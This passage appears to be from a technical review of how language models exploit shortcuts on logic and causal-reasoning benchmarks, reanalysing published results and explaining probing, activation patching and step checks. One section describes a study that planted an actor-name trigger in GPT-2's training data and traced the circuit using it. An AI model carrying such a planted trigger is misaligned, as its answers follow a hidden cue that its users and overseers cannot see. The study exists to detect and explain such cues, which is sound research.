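*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the standard demonstration. Each problem in its SimpleLogic test lists facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("anyone smart and cautious is sad") and a query ("is Alice sad?"). The answer is True if the facts and rules prove the query. The choice of adjectives does not affect the answer, and each problem takes at most six reasoning steps.

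Two generators produce the problems. The rule-first generator draws facts and rules at random and then works out the label. The label-first generator assigns True or False to every adjective and then draws facts and rules that fit those values. Both cover the whole range of problems. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) after training on data from one generator or the other. Each dataset has 560,000 examples, split into training, validation and test sets.

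| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Training on both kinds of data did not solve the problem. The resulting model scored over 95% at every depth on new items from the same mixture, but only 55% on six-step items from a slightly altered label-first generator.

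Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with $n$ layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem of up to $n-2$ steps. A BERT whose weights they set by hand scored 100% on problems of up to ten steps, but training produced a different solution.

One cue a model could learn during training is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, so problems with more rules more often have the answer True. In the rule-first data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules are True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

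Path questions have the same property, because an extra arrow never removes a path. In random graphs with four nodes A, B, C and D, where every arrow points to a later letter, the answer to "Does A cause D?" is Yes in 17% of graphs with one arrow, 47% with two, 85% with three and 100% with four or more. This cue follows from what the question means, not from a mistake in the data.

A designer can remove a cue by discarding items until it no longer predicts the label, but this gets expensive. If a fraction $P>0.5$ of the items with some feature are True, the designer keeps all the False ones and as many True ones, which is $2(1-P)$ of the total. The generator then has to produce $1/(2(1-P))$ times as many items:

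| Feature | Share True | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, and a certain average rule length | 0.975 | 20 times |
| The same, and 58 rules | 0.991 | 56 times |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features together is infeasible, which is true when the method is discarding random items. Matched pairs with opposite answers, described in the previous section, balance many features at once without discarding anything, but only the features that both members of a pair share.

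They removed the rule-count cue from most of the data and retrained the model, and its accuracy on six-step label-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. They also tested the original model on the balanced data, where its six-step accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, and they say that only reliance on the rule count can explain the fall. But the retrained model also did worse on the balanced items than on the original ones (94.4% against 97.0%), so the balanced items are probably somewhat harder for any model. Subtracting this 2.6-point difference from the original model's 7.2-point fall leaves roughly 4.6 points attributable to the cue.

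### Corr2Cause

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark with an uneven share of Yes answers and several surface cues. Each problem lists which variables correlate, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If there are no hidden variables, the only causal graph that fits has arrows from A and B to C, so "A directly causes C" follows. If we know only that A correlates with B, either could be the cause, so neither "A directly causes B" nor "B directly causes A" follows.

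Of the 207,972 items, 18.57% have the answer Yes. This share rises with the number of variables in the graph, from 0% with two variables to 3.3% with three, 7.5% with four, 13.0% with five and 18.9% with six, so the number of variables is itself a weak cue to the answer. On the test set used for the published scores, a model that always answers No would get an accuracy of 84.77% and an F1 of 0.

None of the 17 models tested without further training was more accurate than always answering No, which scores 84.77%. GPT-3 Ada matched that accuracy because it always answered No, and its F1 was 0. GPT-3 Curie always answered Yes, which gave it an accuracy of 15.23% and an F1 of 26.43%, higher than GPT-3.5's F1 of 21.69%.

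The Yes share for each type of claim can also be calculated from the published scores. It ranges from 7% for one of the two wordings of the claim that one variable indirectly causes another, to 32% for claims that two variables have a common effect. The table compares GPT-4 and the best untuned model by F1, a version of BART already trained on NLI, with a rule that answers Yes to every common-effect question and No to everything else, without using the premise. The rule's scores and the balanced accuracies are calculated from the counts implied by the published scores.

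| Model or rule | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always No | 84.8 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Always Yes | 15.2 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| Yes to common-effect questions only | 78.9 | 33.8 | 61.1 |
| BART (trained on NLI) | 78.5 | 33.4 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4 | 64.6 | 29.1 | 57.7 |

The rule has a higher F1 than all 17 models. It answers Yes 373 times and is right 121 times, while BART answered Yes 383 times and was right 121 times. BART may well have been following something close to this rule, though matching totals don't prove it.

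The fine-tuned models' scores look excellent. Jin and colleagues then changed the test set in two ways without retraining the models. They paraphrased the claims, for example replacing "directly causes" with "directly affects", and renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The table gives F1 for five of the 17 fine-tuned models.

| Fine-tuned model | Original test | Paraphrased | Renamed |
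|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (trained on NLI) | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| BERT-Base | 69.3 | 61.1 | 35.2 |

The changes were based on an analysis of which phrases predict the label. Phrases such as "a cause for" and "for D" were strongly associated with No. The original test may also have been too easy, because Jin and colleagues later found duplicate items in the version they had used, including some that appeared in more than one split.

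The drops are large, but F1 exaggerates how much the best model lost. By the implied counts, renaming lowered RoBERTa-Large's Yes-accuracy from 97% to 61%, but its No-accuracy only from 98.5% to 96.8%. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity ($d'$) fell by about half, from 4.1 to 2.1, and its criterion ($c$) rose from 0.1 to 0.8, a shift towards answering No. GPT2-Large's F1 of 32.0, by contrast, is only 5.6 points above the 26.4 that always answering Yes would score.

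Reversing the alphabet brings in new letters and also makes the variables appear in reverse alphabetical order. Renaming A, B and C to U, V and W would test the effect of new letters alone.

The changed items are no harder as causal problems, and there is some evidence that prompted models can handle them. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) broke the task into sub-questions that follow the steps of a causal discovery algorithm. This improved the performance of five language models, and the gains persisted under renaming and paraphrase.

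### Axiomatic training

Vashishtha and colleagues trained a 67-million-parameter model from scratch on about 175,000 path questions, so its performance could not have come from pretraining on other text. Their results show an unusually clear case of a shortcut that persists in out-of-distribution testing.

One version of the model was trained only on forward chains of three to six nodes, and another on a mixture of forward chains and chains with randomly reversed arrows. On forward chains of 7 to 15 nodes, the forward-only model scored between 0.87 and 0.99. At 15 nodes it scored 0.87, compared with 0.66 for the mixed model. On chains with much longer node names, the forward-only model scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Anyone who ran only these two tests would choose the forward-only model.

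A fully reversed chain reads "B causes A. C causes B. D causes C." and so on. The order rule goes by which name appears first, so it gives the correct answer only for the question about B and A. If the questions cover all pairs of nodes equally, its accuracy on $n$ nodes is one divided by the number of pairs, or $2/(n(n-1))$.

| Nodes | Order rule (calculated) | Forward-only model | Mixed model |
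|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.91 |

The forward-only model's results are close to the calculated values. Its accuracy is 0.13, whereas guessing at random would give about 0.5. With $a=0.07$, the formula at the start of this section gives $m=0.93$, so the model behaves as if it used the order rule on 93% of items. Longer chains and longer names had not reduced its use of the rule at all.

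The mixed model clearly does something better, but reversed chains are somewhat less new to it than Vashishtha and colleagues suggest. They describe fully reversed chains as absent from the training data, yet report that one of their two mixed training sets contains about 12,000 of them, because reversing arrows at random sometimes reverses every arrow in a chain. The other mixed set, used for the table, probably has several thousand.

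Branching graphs are a better test of the mixed models, which were trained only on chains. The best mixed model overall scored 0.88 on branching graphs with five nodes and 0.68 on those with 12, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 for GPT-4 without examples. Vashishtha and colleagues compare such scores with a 50% random baseline, but random guessing scores 50% however many of the correct answers are Yes. If they drew their questions evenly from all ordered pairs of nodes, 27% of the answers would be Yes on six-node chains with random arrows, and 12% on 15-node chains. Always answering No would then score 73% and 88% respectively. It is hard to judge how good the scores are without knowing the number of Yes items in each test set.

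They also used LoRA to tune a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the same kind of yes/no labels, and tested it on two benchmarks it had not trained on. On d-separation questions from CLEAR, a test of how well models understand causal graphs, accuracy rose from 60% to 70% for yes/no questions and from 33% to 50% for multiple choice. The paper's introduction gives the first gain as 30% to 70%, which doesn't match its results table. All the CLEAR scores, including GPT-4's 63.33% and 36.67%, fit a test with only 30 questions of each type. If so, the tuned model got three more yes/no questions and five more multiple-choice questions right than it did before tuning.

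The result on Corr2Cause is stronger. Tuning on path questions raised F1 from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29. Accuracy was only 0.70, well below the 0.85 of always answering No, but balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to about 0.65, because Yes-accuracy rose from 23% to 57% while No-accuracy stayed at about 74%. A model that always gives the same answer cannot produce these numbers. This result and the same group's d-separation result mentioned earlier therefore count against Deshmukh and Gupta's claim that ordinary fine-tuning on causal questions always produces such a model.

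### Problems of at most three steps

Models can fail on long reasoning chains for many reasons, so those failures are hard to interpret. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (2025), used problems that take at most three steps. A typical premise is "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid", and the model decides whether a short conclusion follows. They tuned eight models on 100,000 problems, with equal numbers of Yes and No items at each depth from zero to three steps. They then tested the models on 1,000 new problems of the same kind and on problems from simplified versions of the two SimpleLogic generators. The table gives accuracy (%) on three-step problems.

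| Model | Same generator | Rule-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 96.4 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 97.6 | 90.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 97.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 76.8 | 57.2 | 51.2 |
| o3-mini, untuned | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 |

The smaller tuned models do considerably worse on problems from the two other generators. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B don't, although Ariyani and colleagues say that all the tuned models do. Each score is based on about 250 items, so differences of a point or two mean little.

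The researchers then compared the three test sets and found two differences that looked harmless. The label-first problems sometimes repeat a premise, and both SimpleLogic generators put all the plain facts at the end of the list. Even Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy on the SimpleLogic problems when the researchers repeated up to ten premises, and it lost up to 14 points when they moved the plain facts to the front. So a model can do well on two unfamiliar generators and still lose accuracy after an edit that doesn't change the logic.

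Adding repeated premises to the training data reduced the first weakness, and varying the position of facts reduced the second. But accuracy on three-step label-first problems fell after the second change. The changes seem to have patched individual weaknesses more than they taught the model the rules of inference.

### Random characters and GPT-5

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) compared types of network on SimpleLogic problems. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can draw on the whole input, while in a decoder, the usual design for chat models, each token can draw only on earlier ones. BART and Flan-T5 combine the two. They trained each model on 40,000 problems of zero to seven steps and tested it on problems of up to 11 steps. One test set used ordinary adjectives, and the other replaced them with random characters such as "a#d}".

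| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy, words (%) | AUROC, words | Accuracy, random characters (%) | AUROC, random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 71 | 0.76 | 61 | 0.60 |
| BART (both) | 74 | 0.62 | 55 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5 (both) | 76 | 0.66 | 54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (decoder) | 73 | 0.50 | 53 | 0.60 |

On the word problems, BERT has the lowest accuracy of the four models but the highest AUROC. Qwen has an accuracy of 73% and an AUROC of 0.50, which is hard to explain if the test is balanced between Yes and No answers. If most correct answers are No, a model that nearly always outputs No would get both scores.

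There is some evidence that the correct answer to most of the test items is No. Before tuning, only 5.8% of Qwen's outputs contained a usable label, and Roy and colleagues counted failed calls as No (coded 0). If they did this for all the unusable outputs, at least 94% of Qwen's recorded answers were No, yet its accuracy was 65%. In that case, between 59% and 71% of the items must be No, and the tuned model's 73% accuracy would be only a little better than always answering No. The AUROC might also have been calculated from a different score than the one used to produce the answers. Either way, the comparison between encoders and decoders is weaker than the title suggests, especially as the models also differ in size and pretraining.

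Much larger models that write out their reasoning did far better without any tuning. GPT-5 scored 100% on both test sets, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% on words but only about 65% on random characters. GPT-5 took about 90 hours on a test set that BART finished in six minutes. Given these results and o3-mini's scores above, the failures in this section can't be generalized to all language models. They mostly concern models that answer immediately after training on labels alone.

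### Building the test sets

**The Yes share should be the same in every test set and at every depth.** A test set with an overall Yes share of 50% can still reward a shortcut. If half the items need one step and 80% of them are Yes, while the other half need five steps and 20% are Yes, then answering Yes to every one-step item and No to every five-step item scores 80%. The Gemma test sets described earlier, with Yes shares from 0.15% to 100%, show how much uneven shares can distort a comparison.

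Balancing by depth requires defining depth for No items, which have no path to measure. One option is to use the length the path would have had. For example, in a chain of seven nodes, the question could be whether the first node causes the fifth. The No version reverses the arrow between the third and fourth nodes, while the Yes version reverses the arrow between the sixth and seventh. Both items then have the same depth, the same number of statements and one reversed arrow.

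Results should be reported separately for each depth, with Yes-accuracy, No-accuracy and the number of items. With 300 items at one depth, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Separate reporting can also reveal problems with the test. In the d-separation results of Vashishtha and colleagues, one small model scores 0.61 on 12-node chains, 0.80 on 13 and 0.44 on 14. Stanford AIMS Lab's version of that test has 500 questions per length, and if the small model took the same test, jumps this large are not sampling noise. They could occur if the share of questions whose correct answer is Yes varies with length and the model leans towards one answer.

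The test should include a solver's ceiling, which is the score of a short program that answers every question from the finished text, not the generator's internal graph. The score should be 100%. If it is lower, some items have wrong labels, repeated names or missing statements. The program can't test whether the wording is clear, so a strong reasoning model is a useful second check. GPT-5's perfect score on the random-character problems shows that they were solvable.

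**It helps to score the known shortcuts, as well as the model, on each test set.** If the order rule gets 100% on the longer chains, a model's high score on them is not evidence that it avoids the rule. It also helps to change one thing at a time and to include a fresh set from the original generator as a baseline for any drop in accuracy.

### What a failure can mean

A low score on unfamiliar problems does not by itself show that the model uses a shortcut. The model may lack the capacity for the task, be unable to handle longer inputs, or make errors because the wording is new.

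| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Items of familiar length and wording on which the cue gives the wrong answer | Accuracy well below 50% on a balanced set |
| Too little capacity | Train a fresh copy of the model on the new kind of item | The copy fails too, even on its training items |
| Too many steps | Longer chains of reasoning in a text of constant length | Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows |
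| Too long a text | The same short chain with more irrelevant statements | Accuracy falls although the number of steps stays the same |
| Unfamiliar wording | The same graphs with new names or phrases | Accuracy falls even on one-step items |

The direction of the errors is the best sign of a shortcut. A confused model tends towards 50% accuracy on a balanced test, or towards giving the same answer every time, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. Only a systematically wrong rule produces a score like the forward-only model's 0.13. A score near 50% doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a cue that is uninformative on the new items also gives about 50%.

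The capacity control can mislead when the copy succeeds. BERT scored 99% on six-step label-first problems after training on them, but it might have used cues specific to that generator. The hand-set weights avoid this problem by showing that the network can carry out the correct procedure, although they don't show that training could find it.

Text length and the number of steps often change together, but not always. The 15-node sample item mentioned at the start has its answer in the first sentence. A model that fails such an item has trouble with the length of the text rather than the number of steps.

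The way a model encodes position can also cause errors. Most language models encode each token's position in the text, and Vashishtha and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. With rotary encoding, a common method, the mixed model did best on branching graphs but scored only 0.51 on three-node chains with long names. A model trained on the same data without any position information scored 1.00 on those chains. Only the handling of position had changed, so a shortcut learned from the data alone would not explain the difference.

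On problems with random characters, Qwen's accuracy dropped to chance at three steps and Flan-T5's at four, although both had trained on problems of up to seven steps. BERT's accuracy didn't drop to chance until seven. Depth alone can't explain failures so far inside the training range, which suggests that the wording caused them. A further check would be to train the model briefly on one-step problems with random characters and then test it on deeper ones. If accuracy recovers at every depth, the model had already learned the procedure, and the names caused its errors.

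## Looking at the model's internals and written steps

Every test so far changes the input and records the answer. If the model's weights are available, a tester can also examine the numbers the model computes between input and answer, and change them to see what happens to the answer. If the model writes out its reasoning, the tester can check and edit the steps. These methods help when a model passes the behavioural tests but may still rely on a cue that nobody thought to test.

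### Probing for an intermediate fact

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer updates. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a hidden state. Suppose each premise links A to B and B to C, each arrow is equally likely to point either way, and the question is whether A causes C. A model that traces the arrows has to work out whether A causes B, so the tester can probe for that fact:

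1. Freeze the fine-tuned model, run it on a few thousand items, and save the hidden state $h$ of the last prompt token at one layer.
2. Label each item with a search program, according to whether B is reachable from A.
3. Train a classifier on some of the items, usually $P(\text{reachable})=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$, adjusting only $w$ and $b$.
4. Score it on items with new graphs, then repeat for the other layers.

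A high score may reflect what the probe memorised, not what the model worked out. A control task measures how well the probe can memorise. If the node names come from a fixed list, the tester gives each name a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the label of the first name in the question. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising names. A probe that scores 90% on the real fact and 55% on the control task has probably found information about the fact in the hidden states. If the control score is 85%, it is hard to tell whether the probe found that information or memorised names.

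A probe can also score well by picking up the final answer instead of the intermediate fact. In this example, a hidden state that contained only the final answer would let a probe get the intermediate fact right 75% of the time, because B is always reachable when the answer is Yes and unreachable in two thirds of the No items. It is safer to probe only the No items, with B reachable in half of them and unreachable in the other half.

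### Probes on four logic datasets

In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023), Pirozelli, José and colleagues used probes to test whether training on one logic dataset helps with others. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on each of four datasets, froze the resulting models, and trained a new output layer, the probe, on top of each. The probes predict the final label rather than an intermediate fact. The table gives their accuracy (%).

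| Model fine-tuned on | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | SimpleLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained only) | 32.9 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| FOLIO | 55.1 | 27.3 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| LogicNLI | 36.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| RuleTaker | 40.3 | 36.0 | 99.4 | 62.9 |
| SimpleLogic | 32.9 | 25.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |
| Always the most common label | 35.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

On every dataset, the model fine-tuned on it scored at least 14 points higher than any of the others. The model trained on SimpleLogic learned nothing that helped elsewhere. Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learned statistical features of their datasets. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in wording, in the number of possible labels and in average length (from 64 to 467 words), any of which could hinder transfer.

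They also trained a probe on each layer. Accuracy stayed close to that of the pretrained model in the lower and middle layers and rose sharply in the last few, which they take as another sign of dataset-specific features. This seems to be weaker evidence, because a model that really worked through several steps would also have the answer only in its later layers. The probes also read the hidden state of a single special token, so they would miss facts stored elsewhere. SimpleLogic was the exception, with some improvement in the first layers, which fits a shallow cue such as the number of premises.

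Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, probe for something closer to an intermediate fact: whether a possible next step follows from what is known. At six points in a proof, they append three steps that follow and three that do not, and train a probe to tell them apart. They report that fine-tuning mostly improved how models generate steps and had less effect on their internal representations.

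### A decodable fact may go unused

A probe can find a fact that has no effect on the model's answer. It might decode the number of statements from a model that traces arrows perfectly, or whether A causes B from a model that follows the order rule. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) notes that linear probes reveal correlations but not a causal role in reasoning.

Two papers illustrate this gap. An attention head is a component that lets each token draw information from other tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), researchers identified the heads whose outputs best predicted the model's preferred answer. Intervening on these heads did not have consistently larger effects than intervening on randomly chosen ones. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) describes a more striking case from research on social bias.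 In one model, head scores for unfairness had a correlation of −0.95 with scores for response length, which suggested that the heads were really tracking length, but an intervention ruled this out.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a fact, since the fact may be encoded at another token or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

### Copying activations into a flipped twin

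To find out whether the model uses a fact, the tester has to change it inside the model. Activation patching does this with pairs of items that have opposite answers. The tester runs the model on "A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C?" and saves its hidden states. The tester then runs it on the second item, which replaces "B causes C" with "C causes B", and overwrites one hidden state with the corresponding one from the first run. Nothing else differs from a normal run of the second item, so any change in the answer comes from the copied state.

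If $d$ is the log-odds of Yes, the effect is

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{No item}}}{d_{\text{Yes item}}-d_{\text{No item}}}$$

If $d$ is 3 on the Yes item, −2 on the No item and 1 after patching, the copied state restores 60% of the difference and flips the answer. The tester can also copy a state from the corrupted run into the correct one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that this tests whether a component is necessary, whereas copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state can restore the correct answer.

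The twins have to match closely. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a program that rewrites one sentence of a path-type problem, keeps the question word for word, and confirms by search that the answer has changed. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which traces a shortcut based on parts of drug names, kept only the 168 sets of prompts with identical token length, so that each position had a counterpart.

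Patching in the last token's state from the last layer will nearly always transfer the answer, but this only shows that the model was about to output it. A patch is more informative if it carries an intermediate fact and changes the answer only when that fact matters. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) therefore counts a patch only if it shifts the log-odds by more than 1 where a constraint applies and by no more than 1 where the researchers have removed it. For path questions, patching in "A causes B" should affect the answer if B causes C, but not otherwise.

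If a model always answers Yes, its answers don't differ between inputs, so patching has no difference in answers to restore. Patching can still trace differences in the model's log-odds, if there are any.

### A planted shortcut in GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a cue they had planted. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews (72 of 24,862), and each name always went with one label. They call the actor in positive reviews "Good" and the one in negative reviews "Bad". At test time, they swapped the names in about 10,000 reviews.

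| Test reviews | Original name (%) | Good actor (%) | Bad actor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

To find which components used the cue, the researchers took 200 positive reviews with the Bad actor and made a twin of each with a neutral name of the same gender and token length. They then used path patching, which copies one component's output at a time from the twin's run into the original's and controls which later components receive it. The name's effect came mainly from one attention head near the end of the network, with two others contributing less. These heads attended to the name and pushed the output towards a label. They got their information about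 the name largely from the first layer.

Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers ran reviews with neutral names but copied in only this circuit's activity from the Bad actor runs, they reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. When they switched off the heads, the average drop in accuracy from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. Based on the published accuracies, the remaining drop was 0.8 points for the Bad actor on positive reviews and 11.3 points for the Good actor on negative ones.

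This is about the strongest evidence for a shortcut that one can get, but the shortcut was easier to find because the researchers knew what to look for and a name occupies a few adjacent tokens. The order rule would probably be harder to trace to a few attention heads because it depends on comparing positions across the whole premise.

### Patching reasoning problems

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the JustLogic researchers, applied patching to logic problems without fine-tuning the models. A typical prompt reads "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", and the paired prompt makes B true, which changes the answer from True to False. There are 20,000 such pairs. Qwen3-8B got 87.0% of the original problems right but only 75.4% of the pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the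 figures were 63.9% and 38.4%.

The researchers patched only the pairs that a model got right. The states that mattered were at the value of the changed fact in the early layers, at the end of the formula in the middle layers, and at the end of the question in the late layers. When the formula came before the facts, the first and last of these locations still mattered, but patching the end of the formula had no effect. This was expected, because a decoder's state at that point can't depend on a fact that comes later in the prompt.

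These results show where the model carries the information, but not how it uses it. In the example above, a shortcut that answers True whenever the word "False" appears among the facts gets both twins right, and it would also depend on the value of B. The study covers 11 kinds of logical rule, so one such shortcut could not explain all the results, but a separate shortcut for each kind of formula might. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the results also don't explain how the models fail.

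Combining a probe with a patch gives stronger evidence. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), researchers tested a model that runs the same layers several times on ten-step problems. They used a probe to find the part of a hidden state that encodes the current entity, then replaced only that part with its counterpart from another problem. The final answer then followed the other problem's entity in 79% to 97% of cases. When both problems had the same entity at that point, the answer mostly stayed the same. So the intermediate result could be read from this model's hidden state, and the model used it to produce the answer.

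### Attention to the word "No"

Researchers have also looked inside models for the source of answer bias. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, tested models on yes/no questions from five reasoning datasets, four of which they converted from other formats. In most cases, the models had higher precision than recall, meaning they answered Yes less often than they should have.

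The prompts told the models to answer Yes or No, and the researchers suspected that some attention heads favoured the word "No" in that instruction. For a given head, let $a_{i,\text{Yes}}$ and $a_{i,\text{No}}$ be the attention that token $i$ pays to the two words. The negative attention score is

$$\text{NAS}=\sum_i (a_{i,\text{Yes}}+a_{i,\text{No}})\ln\frac{a_{i,\text{No}}}{a_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

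where the sum runs over the tokens after the instruction. A token that pays 0.05 to "Yes" and 0.15 to "No" adds 0.20 × ln 3 = 0.22. Equal attention adds nothing, and a head that hardly looks at either word scores near zero.

The score summed over all heads had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.63 with the model's confidence in "No". Between 74% and 80% of the 100 highest-scoring heads were the same across general knowledge, mathematics and logic.

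The researchers then tuned the highest-scoring heads one at a time on questions where the model knew the answer but had wrongly said No. The correct answer to these questions was always Yes, so they stopped training early to avoid creating a bias towards Yes. The table shows some results before and after tuning.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 0.720 → 0.757 | 0.859 → 0.815 | 0.555 → 0.683 | 0.675 → 0.743 |
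| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.537 → 0.545 | 0.587 → 0.531 | 0.336 → 0.838 | 0.428 → 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.501 → 0.512 | 0.518 → 0.509 | 0.163 → 0.782 | 0.247 → 0.617 |

Most of the rise in F1 looks like a shift in the threshold for answering Yes, though Yu and colleagues take it as evidence of better reasoning. By these scores, Mistral's share of Yes answers on GSM8K rose from about 16% to 77%, while Youden's J stayed near zero (0.01 and 0.02). Always answering Yes would give an F1 of 0.67. On MuSiQue, Llama gained accuracy, but its sensitivity ($d'$) was about 1.4 both before and after tuning. Tuning helped there because the model already separated Yes items from No items but had its threshold in the wrong place.

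Training only on Yes answers could raise recall regardless of which heads it changed. Tuning random heads gave worse results, which is some evidence that the chosen heads matter. But in some runs F1 improved while the attention score rose, so the score is not a reliable substitute for counting answers.

In a follow-up study, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) compare yes/no questions with a choice between two written-out statements. When a model lacked the relevant knowledge, the yes/no form produced a stronger bias towards No in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. They describe No as a shortcut that models take when they lack the knowledge to answer. Putting the relevant facts in the prompt reduced the bias, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it in most cases.

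The attention score does not match that last result well. For Llama, the average score per token fell from about 5.9 to 1.6 when the prompt included the facts, and to about 4.7 when the model wrote out its reasoning. Song and colleagues consider this consistent with the behaviour because the score fell less with reasoning than with facts. But the score still fell with reasoning, while the bias generally rose. This mismatch may arise because the average covers many more tokens when the model writes out its reasoning.

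The way a model distributes its attention can also bias it towards Yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports that moving attention away from the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) in late layers reduced this bias. The same change raised accuracy by only about one point on questions with the options A and B.

### Checking the written steps

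When a model writes out its reasoning on a path question, a solver can check each step. If the model infers that A causes D because A causes C and C causes D, the solver checks that both facts appear in the premise or in earlier steps, and that the conclusion follows. It should also check that the final answer matches the last step. One path is enough to prove a Yes answer, but to prove a No answer, the steps have to cover every node reachable from the starting point. A model that follows only one branch before writing "so there is no path" hasn't proved the No answer, even if every step along that branch is valid.

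Zhou and colleagues check steps in logic problems for validity, relevance (whether a later step uses the conclusion) and atomicity (whether the step applies just one rule). Training on solutions in ordinary language gave the largest and most consistent gains in accuracy, while training on symbolic solutions produced cleaner chains of single-rule steps, so answers and steps can improve separately. They check validity and atomicity with another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which was right on over 98% of 200 hand-checked steps. At 98% per step with independent errors, it would be right on every step of a ten-step proof only about 82% of the time. A solver avoids this problem where the steps are simple enough to parse.

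Another test is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes too. The tester replaces "so A causes C" with "so A does not cause C" and lets the model continue. If the answer changes accordingly, the model used the step. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the step because it contradicted the premises, as a careful reasoner should.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a more controlled version. For each step, the researchers write a version of the problem with one fact changed, so that the step names a different entity. They make sure the prompt contains the facts needed to continue from that entity, then patch the changed step into the original run. As a positive control, they patch the fact in the prompt and let the model rewrite all its steps, which gives an upper limit on how many answers can change.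 As a sanity check, they patch after the answer has appeared, which should change no answers.

The simplest comparison is between the model's answers with and without written steps. The prompts for path questions in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) are a good template, since they differ only in a field that tells the model to think step by step. Both conditions use the same items, so McNemar's test applies. Accuracy should be reported separately for Yes and No items, because the steps may change only the model's bias toward one answer.

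There are theoretical reasons to expect written steps to make a difference on large graphs. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) explains that transformers can't solve path questions in general without written steps, if a widely believed but unproven conjecture holds. In its experiments on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, models with enough room for steps reached perfect accuracy at every size. A model may not need the steps on a three-node chain, so getting the same answer without them is not evidence of a shortcut.

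### Fine-tuning can remove the steps

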